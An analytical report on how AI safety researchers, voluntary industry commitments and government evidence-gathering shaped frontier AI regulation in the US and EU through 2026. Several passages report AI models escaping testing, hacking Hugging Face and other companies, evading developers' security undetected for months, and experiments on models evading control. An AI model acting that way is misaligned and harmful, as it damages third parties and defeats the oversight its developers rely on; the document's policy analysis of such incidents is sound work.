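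The November midterm elections gave OpenAI another reason to distance itself from Leading the Future. The super PAC was spending millions against Alex Bores, co-author of New York's RAISE Act, while OpenAI was trying to work with legislators on similar laws. Jain's remark about congressional staff suggests that the connection was also hurting the company's reputation in Congress. A lobbyist could have recommended the 1 June statement for that reason alone, especially after the public argument of 28 May.

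Safety incidents better explain what OpenAI did later. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53 after its own models had escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A year earlier, Lehane had sought a way for OpenAI to satisfy that law by joining other schemes. The hack gave the company an obvious reason to change its position, whether or not staff were also asking it to.

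Models became much more capable over these months, which could explain a gradual move towards regulation. Growing capabilities are a less convincing explanation for why OpenAI supported one Illinois bill in early April and a very different one by mid-May. The company would need to have learned something important about its technology in those five weeks, and the spokesperson gave no example.

Researchers and other employees say they helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with legislators. As Dür warns, that shows only what they believe. The case for staff influence is strongest for the 1 June statement, because employees made a specific request and got a specific answer soon afterwards. For the Illinois bills, staff pressure was one of several causes, and OpenAI might well have changed its position without it.

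### Staff money

*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven current OpenAI employees gave the Guardrails Alliance more than $215,000. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who works on reducing AI's harms to society, gave $200,000 of it, and three colleagues gave $5,000 each. Cerón Uribe also gave $200,000 to a super PAC supporting Bores, and smaller sums directly to Bores, Scott Wiener and a third candidate.

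Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told WIRED he was worried that his four years of research would go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. He spent over $400,000 on trying to change the law, which suggests he was not confident that he could change OpenAI from the inside.

Sneha Revanur, the president of Encode, had a kinder interpretation: OpenAI's employees feel free to oppose their leaders openly. OpenAI had said in its June statement that employees could donate as they liked in a personal capacity. It was defending Brockman's right to do the same, so it could hardly have denied that right to employees.

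### Letters and petitions

In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn", an open letter calling for ways for employees to raise the alarm if a lab endangers safety. Zvi's *OpenAI #8* discusses the letter alongside OpenAI's use of non-disparagement agreements. That September, more than a hundred current and former lab employees urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047. He vetoed it, and OpenAI never dropped its opposition to the bill.

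The July 2026 petition "pacing the frontier", which concerned the speed of frontier development, was much larger, with more than 1,000 backers. Curi counts it among the letters that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed at important moments between the companies and the government. Support on that scale makes it hard for executives to dismiss a worry as the concern of only a few safety researchers, but signing doesn't commit anyone to act if the company refuses.

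In September, Lehane called for standards on slowing or stopping development, a proposal that was close to the petition's subject and went further than OpenAI's June blueprint. The petition may have made the proposal easier to agree on inside OpenAI, but the timing alone is weak evidence that it did, because by then the company had also had to explain how its models came to hack Hugging Face.

### Resignations

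Resignations make researchers' threats to leave more believable, but each one also removes a critic from the company. The people most willing to quit over safety are often the ones who would have argued hardest for it internally.

Researchers have so far had modest success in changing their labs' positions. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left in May 2024 and criticised the company. Altman and Brockman responded by publicly reaffirming their commitment to safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). The company still closed his team. Barrett's *AI safety shake-up* (2026) reported that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic quit in February 2026 and warned publicly about the risks. Two months later OpenAI was supporting SB 3444. The resignations may have encouraged colleagues to speak up about the bill,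 but they did not stop the company from backing it.

Anthropic had its own dispute later in the year. By 9 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, had resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. Several colleagues still at Anthropic endorsed his concerns. This is unusual, because people who agree with a departing critic usually have good reasons to keep quiet. It suggests that Anthropic tolerates a fair amount of public dissent, or that punishing it would do the company too much harm.

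Coxon's resignation cannot explain Anthropic's support for binding federal rules, because the company had already proposed them in June. His criticism was of Anthropic's internal practices. A lab can support strict laws and still disappoint its researchers in how it runs its own tests, so showing that his complaint succeeded would require separate evidence, such as a change in those practices.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

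Researchers also complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, according to Curi. The dispute began when the company asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. After a clash with senior officials, any compromise had to be acceptable to Anthropic's scientists as well as the government.

Unlike in the OpenAI case, staff here may have stopped a company from softening its position, which leaves much less evidence than a reversal. Any such influence is also hard to separate from what the leadership wanted, because Anthropic's executives had asked for the restrictions themselves, and a negotiator can gain from telling the other side that staff would never accept less. To show that the researchers mattered, we would need evidence that executives were ready to sign a compromise and gave it up because of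 them.

### The limits of staff power

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. Curi treats the dismissals as a sign that the company's tolerance for dissent is limited. They came a day after The New York Times quoted Brockman's Slack message, but Curi does not connect the two. A company that builds dangerous technology does need to protect some secrets. Whatever OpenAI's reason, the dismissals could make other employees more careful about speaking to reporters. Outsiders would then hear less about internal disputes, even if researchers kept winning them.

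Researchers who change a lab's position may also reduce its influence on policy. One source close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy. Other policymakers complained that AI companies oppose a proposal one month and support it the next. A White House official disagreed and called OpenAI an incredible partner. The first source's complaint is some evidence that the researchers have influence, since their critics rarely have a reason to credit them with it, but blaming them is also a convenient way to explain why a company has become harder to deal with.

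If officials do stop trusting a lab's commitments, its policy team will have less to offer them in a negotiation. A safety researcher might accept that weaker position to keep the lab from lobbying for something like SB 3444, but would have less reason to if the lab had been about to ask for strong rules. OpenAI, at least, was not retreating from lobbying. It enlarged its policy team in September as efforts to regulate AI spread across the country, according to *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026).

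OpenAI's support for outside checks has limits too. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess whether their models pose catastrophic risks, which the Illinois auditors do not assess. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI sides with Google on the proposal. OpenAI may object only to the frequency, but its staff have not persuaded it to take Anthropic's position on this bill.

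The largest disagreement is about whether new models are safe enough to release. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported from more than two dozen sources that in November employees of OpenAI and Anthropic feared that unreleased models were too unsafe to release. The New Voice of Ukraine's summary of the report, *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, adds that staff accused management of putting winning the race ahead of safety. Holding back a finished model is a much harder test of whether executives will listen than endorsing a state bill, because the lab would give up far more.

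## What happens when labs promise instead of being regulated?

Labs have kept some of their voluntary commitments, but outsiders often cannot tell which ones. Since 2023, companies have helped shape three major arrangements: the commitments they made to the Biden White House, the EU's code of practice, and the accord they signed with President Trump in September 2026. Only the code is backed by law, and it is also the only one that safety researchers are known to have drafted.

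### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies agreed to eight commitments they had negotiated with the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised to test models before release, share information about risks, let outsiders report flaws, and protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who stole them could run the model. They also promised to label AI-generated content, publish what their models can and cannot do, research AI's risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

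The July commitments covered only models more powerful than any the industry then had, so a company some way behind its rivals had little to comply with. In September, when the second group joined, the White House changed the test to compare a new model with the signatory's own best one. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, so both sides at least described the arrangement as temporary.

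Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all 16 companies. It broke each commitment into specific actions and gave a company credit only for what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. The other five must have averaged about 54%, so even the companies that disclosed something left out a good deal.

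A zero means only that a company published nothing the researchers could count. The company may have guarded its weights and had decent reasons not to describe its security in detail, or it may have done nothing. The study recommends that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a way that outsiders can verify, which nobody had required of them in 2023.

High scores also call for some caution. OpenAI had published a long account of GPT-4's risks in March 2023, four months before it promised anything to the White House, so it would probably have earned some of its 83% anyway. The rubric also measured what companies said they did rather than how well it worked, and OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face a year after the study.

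The commitment to share information briefly became a requirement when Biden's executive order of October 2023 made developers report test results. Trump later revoked the order.

### The EU code of practice

Signing the EU's code is optional, but the AI Act duties it covers have applied since 2 August 2025 to everyone who sells general-purpose models in the EU. Following the code is an accepted way for a company to show that it meets those duties, and companies that don't sign have to show it some other way.

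The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting in four working groups, three of which worked on safety. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired the group on assessing risks, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on how companies govern themselves. Their vice-chairs included several AI governance researchers. Safety researchers did not have this kind of control over a text in any of the American cases.

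Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups, could comment on the drafts. Companies that build general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that this gave the big providers a much better chance to make their case than everyone else. The workshops show unequal access, but judging whether they also gave the companies influence requires looking at what happened to the text.

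The safety chapter changed most in its list of risks. The first draft, in November 2024, named six that every provider of a highly capable model would have to assess:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- the use of models to automate AI research
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale discrimination

By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination had moved to a list of risks for companies to consider, and automated AI research no longer had its own entry. The final code kept the other four as mandatory. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the talks because the code neglected risks to reliable information. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the drafters were making important protections optional.

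The drafters may have cut the list to four risks because companies wanted a shorter one. But safety researchers led the drafting, and the remaining risks are the ones many safety researchers worry about most. Both groups could have wanted the same cut for different reasons, as with the narrow list of dangers in the labs' own proposals. Comparing the drafts can't show which explanation is right.

The safety chapter also went from 16 commitments in the third draft to 10 in the final one, partly because the drafters merged some of them. The chapter still requires a company to have qualified independent evaluators test its model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for evaluators and found none. The second exception is practical because few such evaluators exist, but a company that searches half-heartedly might benefit from it.

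The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French lab Mistral signed, though Google warned that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe. xAI signed only the safety chapter, not the ones on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

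By refusing to sign the code, Meta gave up a ready-made way to prove compliance. The Commission had warned that companies that didn't sign could expect more requests for information.

The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €100 billion in revenue, the maximum is €3 billion. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

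### The accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence took about a week from idea to signature. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to a conversation Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping, where he sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and sent round a draft before the executives met Trump for lunch on 29 September. Huang helped gather support among the guests, and two people told Politico that he and administration officials had also helped shape the text.

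The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos were at the lunch, but neither company signed.

The text fits on one page, with another for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of checks that companies developing frontier models should have:

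1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that it does not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
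4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. As Mascellino describes them, the four layers do not require anyone to publish an auditor's findings, and they set no level of danger at which a company must stop.

No safety researcher appears in the accounts of the drafting. Dario Amodei, a former safety researcher, signed, but the people who spoke to Semafor and Politico credited Zuckerberg, Huang and government officials with the text. These sources knew about a meeting of chief executives and might not have known if a lab's safety staff had marked up the draft. Still, a week left little time to consult researchers, and the drafters had no obligation to do so.

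Research may have influenced the accord in a less direct way. Layers of control, internal checking and independent audit, overseen by a board, are standard in banking. AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposed adapting that model for AI labs in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2022). But Zuckerberg runs a large public company with its own auditors, so he could easily have taken the structure from ordinary corporate practice. The clause on hacking has a more obvious origin. Mascellino connects it to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside systems during tests.

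Those incidents also show a weakness in relying on a company's internal controls. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that received such warnings directly might have acted on them, but the failure came after staff had noticed the problem, when the people in charge had to decide what to do about it.

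The accord sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", a word Zuckerberg also used. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, sounded more satisfied, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The signatories, or at least the people celebrating the accord, therefore had different ideas from the beginning about what had been agreed.

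### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord originally had no dates either. The White House task force responsible for it adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes the task force's job as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" on AI. That may be harder than agreeing on dates with six companies.

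On 3 December the task force met those companies and announced two deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the January deadline to review compliance.

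Outsiders can fairly easily check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. It will be much harder to tell whether the auditor has seen enough to judge the controls, and Stan points out that the auditors have no date by which they must finish. The minimum standards are internal, so a company could meet the deadline for them with either a strict document or a vague one, as labs already can with their safety frameworks.

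The dates are still an improvement on September's text because they give journalists and the task force something specific to ask about in January. The accord's audits could also begin more than a year before those under the Illinois law, which start in 2028. A government that needs outside checks on a fast-moving technology by next month will have trouble getting them through legislation.

### The bill that one senator stopped

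While the executives were gathering at the White House, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have made several of these checks compulsory. He sought unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill immediately if nobody objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked the request by objecting.

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to put safety plans in place, give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

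This is much stronger than the accord. Government reviewers, whom the companies could not have chosen, could have found a safety problem before a model went on sale. Unlike the federal evaluator in OpenAI's June blueprint, the board might have been able to block a release, depending on the standards it wrote.

Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner". His last complaint is partly fair, since Warner was asking for immediate passage of a bill that didn't yet have a number, but it applies at least as well to an accord that a few executives and officials had put together in a week.

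Senator Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of shareholders. He was apparently referring to Anthropic. In a leaked prospectus that Reuters reported on that week, the company described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose existential risks. Sam Altman, by contrast, said that OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could make "confident safety decisions".

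Although the bill failed on the same day as the accord, the evidence that the accord caused this is weak. Any senator can block a unanimous consent request, and bills on contested subjects rarely pass that way. Cruz doesn't mention the accord in any of the reasons Roll Call reports. He also said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

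Congress was already struggling with the subject before Zuckerberg's dinner. Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) that in mid-September senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were meeting a "duty of care" by taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Commerce Committee, but that members did not agree on what to do. OpenAI, which later signed a voluntary accord, was therefore also encouraging Congress to write a law.

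There is better evidence from the House that the accord reduced some of the pressure to regulate. After the lunch, Johnson pushed back on calls for regulation, promised only that lawmakers would "continue to assess and further deliberate", and promoted the industry's statement of principles instead of describing a bill. Johnson largely decides what the House votes on, and Zuckerberg was talking to him when the idea came up. We would expect such a conversation if a company were offering a promise in place of a law. But it doesn't prove that Johnson would otherwise have brought a safety bill to the floor, and he had said nothing to suggest he was about to.

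### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic and OpenAI have both gone further than the accord's third layer requires. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff members of METR, the nonprofit that first proposed safety frameworks. In November OpenAI announced a similar arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

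An evaluator who works inside a lab can notice things the lab would not think to report. They can read internal discussions, ask staff what worries them, and compare what the company publishes with what its own tests found. Before evaluators had this kind of access, most outside evaluators had only a short time to test a finished or nearly finished model, using roughly the same interface as a customer.

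The companies keep some control over what the public learns. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's four assessors publish independently, each within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A redaction can protect a trade secret or withhold instructions that would help an attacker, but it can also hide an embarrassing result. Readers can't always tell why something was removed. It would help if evaluators said how much a company had removed and whether they thought the removals were justified.

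Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Both see a company from the inside over a long period, but bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change what it is doing, and the bank can't ask them to leave. METR has no such power over Anthropic, and no US law obliges Anthropic to keep the arrangement. METR's position is better for the public in one way, because it can publish, while US bank examiners' reports are confidential by law.

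The arrangement also depends on a small number of people. METR now has staff inside two competing labs, and those labs control the access it needs to do its work. That gives METR a reason to avoid quarrels with them, even if nobody threatens it. But it also has to protect its reputation for independence, because if it went easy on the labs, it would soon be of little use to them or anyone else. It will be easier to judge how strong each pressure is after METR publishes something that one of the companies clearly dislikes.

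The accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", so Anthropic and OpenAI could probably present these arrangements as meeting its December deadline. A company could also claim to meet the deadline by hiring an accounting firm to review its paperwork for two weeks.

### The three arrangements compared

| | White House commitments, 2023 | EU code of practice, 2025 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
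| Who drafted it | Biden's officials and the companies | Independent experts, several of them safety researchers, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants | Zuckerberg, with help from Huang and Trump's officials |
| Who checks | Nobody officially; outside researchers scored public disclosures two years later | The European Commission, with independent evaluators in most cases | Internal teams, auditors that each company hires, and a board committee |
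| Cost of a breach | Bad publicity | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million if the company has broken the Act | Bad publicity, and perhaps trouble with the White House |
| A company that stays out | Had no duties | Still has to obey the Act | Has no duties |

The last row matters as much as the fines. A company that finds the code too demanding can leave it and argue with the Commission about what the Act requires, but one that objects to the accord can simply not sign, as Microsoft and Amazon did.

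In the United States, a lab that breaks a public promise may face legal action as well as bad publicity. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might have a case against a lab that publicly promised an audit and never hired an auditor. But the commission would have to show that the promise misled people in a way that mattered to them, which makes this a slow and uncertain substitute for a law requiring labs to hire auditors.

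### Do promises lead to laws or replace them?

Supporters of voluntary commitments usually argue that they are fast, technically detailed and useful as a first draft of law. The argument about speed is strong. The accord took a week, while the EU took more than five years to go from the Commission's first proposal for the AI Act to enforcing the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

The case for putting technical detail in promises is weaker, because it depends on whether the people writing them have a reason to include it. The EU's code specifies how many days a company has to report each type of serious incident, but experts spent most of a year on it and had a law to interpret. The 2023 commitments were so vague that researchers had to invent a rubric before they could score them, and the accord fits on a page.

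The history of safety frameworks shows that promises have served as first drafts of regulation, and the accord says it may "make sense to codify" its steps one day. A legislator seeking to require audits in 2027 will be able to ask six companies what their audits cost and what they found. If several of them have managed audits without difficulty, it will be much harder to argue that audits are premature.

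The opposing worry is that a promise removes the pressure to pass a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), an economics paper on environmental policy, models companies that clean up voluntarily to deter campaigns for regulation. Suppose, for illustration, that a strict law is worth 10 to the public and the campaign for it would cost 4, a net gain of 6. If the companies promise something worth 7, the law would add only 3, which is less than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. The promise displaces the law, and the public is better off, with 7 instead of 6.

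This result is more favorable to self-regulation than critics might expect, but it holds only if the companies keep the promise. If they deliver half of it, the public gets 3.5 and should have fought for the law. Campaigners can make the right choice only if they can tell whether companies are keeping the promise, and the study of the 2023 commitments suggests that they often can't. The value of a promise therefore depends heavily on whether outsiders can check it, so a published report from a METR employee with access to a lab's internal discussions is more useful here than another signed commitment.

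Experience in another dangerous industry is not encouraging. American chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care after the 1984 Bhopal disaster, in which a gas leak killed thousands of people in India. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the emissions of members and non-members and found that members improved more slowly. King and Lenox attribute this to the programme's lack of real penalties at the time, which let poor performers join for the good name without changing much. The accord at least includes outside auditors, but it has no penalties either.

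Meta's record makes the accord hard to trust fully. Meta refused to sign the EU's code, which was backed by a regulator. In Illinois it stayed silent while its trade association, CCIA, opposed compulsory audits. A few months later Zuckerberg wrote the accord, which asks every signatory to hire an outside auditor. He may have changed his mind after Meta's own testing incident that summer, which would be reasonable. The simpler explanation is that Meta minds audits much less when it can choose the auditor and faces no fine for ignoring the result. If Congress takes up a bill to make the accord's four layers compulsory, Meta's letter about it should show which explanation is right.

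## Do governments use the evidence that safety researchers supply?

Governments use this evidence selectively. California's legislature took several of the duties in SB 53 from an expert report that Governor Newsom had commissioned, but it dropped the experts' advice on outside audits. Newsom returned to the idea of an emergency shutdown only after AI models had hacked real companies. In federal rulemaking, universities and civil society groups supply more evidence per page than businesses do, but most comments don't visibly change the final rule.

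### Who sends evidence to US agencies

For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran (2026) collected 2,664 public comments on 40 potential federal regulations. Tran then used software to identify the evidence in each comment, whether cited formally, as in a footnote to a journal article, or mentioned informally in the text.

Tran's comparison controls for comment length, because longer comments have more room for citations. After this adjustment, businesses supplied less evidence overall, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies supplied significantly more research and legal sources.

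Tran concludes only that the results complicate the idea that public comments *alone* lead to information capture, a term sometimes used for industry winning by overwhelming regulators with its own evidence. Companies can also bring evidence to private meetings, where their citations aren't counted.

The business category covers far more than the handful of companies that train frontier models, so its average may not reflect what OpenAI or Google sends. Counting citations also undervalues what a lab knows. A lab that describes an unpublished test of its own model has nothing to cite, but its account may be more useful to an official than fifty references to published papers, even though the official can't easily check it.

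Every type of commenter cited its own work, but a small group of organisations made over half of all the self-citations. Self-citation is fine if an organisation has done the best research on a subject, but an official who sees twenty studies with the same conclusion should check how many came from the same organisation.

### What happens to a comment

Supplying evidence is a form of access, but agencies can acknowledge the evidence without acting on it. A court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored important comments, so an agency may cite a comment only to explain why it disagrees or why the rule already covers the point.

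*DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI tools that help people comment on federal rules, includes a test of how often comments affect a rule's wording. It starts with 1,000 provisions that an agency changed or added after taking comments, each paired with a comment. An AI model, GPT-5 mini, then judged whether the final text reflected the comment:

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The rule adopts specific phrasing from the comment | 13.8% |
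| The rule addresses the concern in the agency's own words | 15.8% |
| Same topic, with no sign of influence | 35.0% |
| The agency rejected the suggestion | 35.4% |

Commenters did much better with provisions the agency added than with those it modified. The first two categories made up 58% of the pairs for added provisions, but only about 23% for modified ones. Researchers may therefore have a better chance of influencing a draft by pointing out what is missing than by proposing changes to existing text.

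These figures probably overstate commenters' influence, because the sample excludes every provision that the agency did not change. Shared wording also doesn't prove that a particular comment caused the change. Other groups may have suggested the same phrase, or the agency's lawyers may have already planned to use it.

Some evidence suggests that regulators respond more to better comments. Kinnard (2026) studied comments that members of Congress sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, on rules it proposed between 2010 and 2022. The commission was no more responsive to committee chairs or members of the majority party than to others, but it responded more to longer and more detailed comments. That should encourage researchers who write careful comments and have no political power. However, Kinnard measures responsiveness by whether the final rule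 cites a comment, and an agency can cite a comment without changing the rule.

None of these studies is specifically about rules for frontier labs. In the United States, such rules have come mostly from state legislatures and governors, who don't have to answer every comment they receive.

### The California expert report

California is a better test because its governor asked for the evidence. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he wrote that regulation should rest on "empirical evidence and science", and he then commissioned a group of experts to provide it. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised the bill, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), drew on empirical research, historical cases, and modelling and simulations.

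The report came out in June 2025, and Scott Wiener added binding duties for labs to SB 53 the following month. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill was intended to implement the experts' recommendations. The table compares those recommendations with the law.

| Subject | The experts' advice | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks | Those that go beyond what earlier technologies, such as search engines, already posed | Leaves out harm from information that is already public in much the same form |
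| Which companies | No single threshold, caution about company size, and a way to change the criteria | 10²⁶ computing operations, plus $500 million in revenue for the main duties; only the legislature can change this |
| Public disclosure | Risks, safeguards, and the reasoning behind a claim that a model is safe | Safety frameworks, and summaries of risk assessments for new models |
| Models used inside the lab | Oversight of internal testing as well as of released models | Confidential summaries to the state |
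| Outside assessment | "Essential" | Labs describe their approach to it, but need not hire anyone |
| Incidents | Mandatory reports from developers, voluntary ones from users | Both, though the state may ignore reports from the public |
| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting good-faith reports of danger even when no law has been broken | Protects reports of catastrophic danger, but only from employees who work on such risks |

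The law follows the advice most closely on disclosure and incident reports, and least on outside assessment. It is hard to tell how much of this would have happened without the report, because SB 1047 and the labs' own practices had already supplied many of the ideas, and Wiener might have reused them anyway. But SB 53 had been a modest bill about whistleblowers and public computing until the experts reported, and Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill based on advice he had requested. SB 53 is the strongest case so far of expert evidence influencing an American law on frontier AI.

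One clause of the bill can be traced back to test results. In 2025 OpenAI disclosed that its biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. Google disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. The experts quoted both disclosures in their report, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted them from that report in July 2025. The committee noted that the bill required labs to describe their tests but not the results that would count as dangerous. Wiener agreed to add capability thresholds, and they remain in the final law.

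The labs' testers had therefore helped change a legal text, probably without meaning to. They had written these passages for the documents that accompany a new model. The change required little of their employers, since both companies already used thresholds. The final bill omits a related amendment that would have made labs tell the attorney general when a model first crossed certain thresholds.

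Legislators used the evidence less carefully when they decided which companies to cover. The experts had warned that computing power alone is an imperfect guide to which models are dangerous. In July an amendment added a second test, $100 million in annual revenue, which the committee presented as a response to that warning. But the experts had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size. The amendment took its figure from a lab, and the committee noted that Anthropic had used it in a transparency proposal published nine days before the hearing. Legislators had a reasonable motive for adding the test, which was to spare startups the paperwork.

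According to the legislature's own documents, the committee added an audit requirement to implement the experts' recommendation, comparing labs that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. Public comments on the experts' draft had complained that there were too few qualified auditors, so the committee delayed the requirement until 2030 to give the market time to grow. Two months later the requirement had been removed, and the committee listed its removal among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

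In September 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade associations, which opposed the bill, quoted the report to argue against the bill's revenue threshold and against publishing details of specific vulnerabilities. Anthropic, which supported the bill, quoted the experts' phrase "trust but verify". Both sides could find support in such a long and balanced report, so a quotation from it is poor evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

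In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say that SB 53 took its basic approach from the California report, and they describe that approach as a way of producing evidence for later laws. The group is well informed but not neutral, because one of its members, Cuéllar, co-led the report. He has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised the group, is now at OpenAI. Another member, Michael Chen, went to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives labs' incident reports under the law.

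### Newsom's order of September 2026

On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered a state agency to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws within two months. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, as Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported. The clearest example is the "kill switch", a way to shut a model down completely:

- **2024:** SB 1047 would require developers to be able to shut a model down. Newsom vetoes it.
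- **June 2025:** The expert report does not mention a kill switch, according to Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*.
- **July 2025:** Wiener agrees that SB 53 should make labs disclose whether they could shut a model down, without requiring them to be able to.
- **September 2025:** The final bill's list of what a safety framework must cover leaves out even this disclosure.
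- **September 2026:** Newsom asks for advice on requiring a kill switch that an outside body would test on an ongoing basis.
- **November 2026:** The agency recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes what had changed: people apparently trying to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that defeated their developers' security and hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. The governor's press release, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026), names the attack on Hugging Face.

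Real incidents seem to have revived the idea of a kill switch when research had not. In 2025, legislators read the Assembly committee's description of several experiments on models evading control, but they passed a law without a kill switch, and the experts Newsom had chosen did not ask for one. The idea returned within weeks of the public learning that models had broken into real companies.

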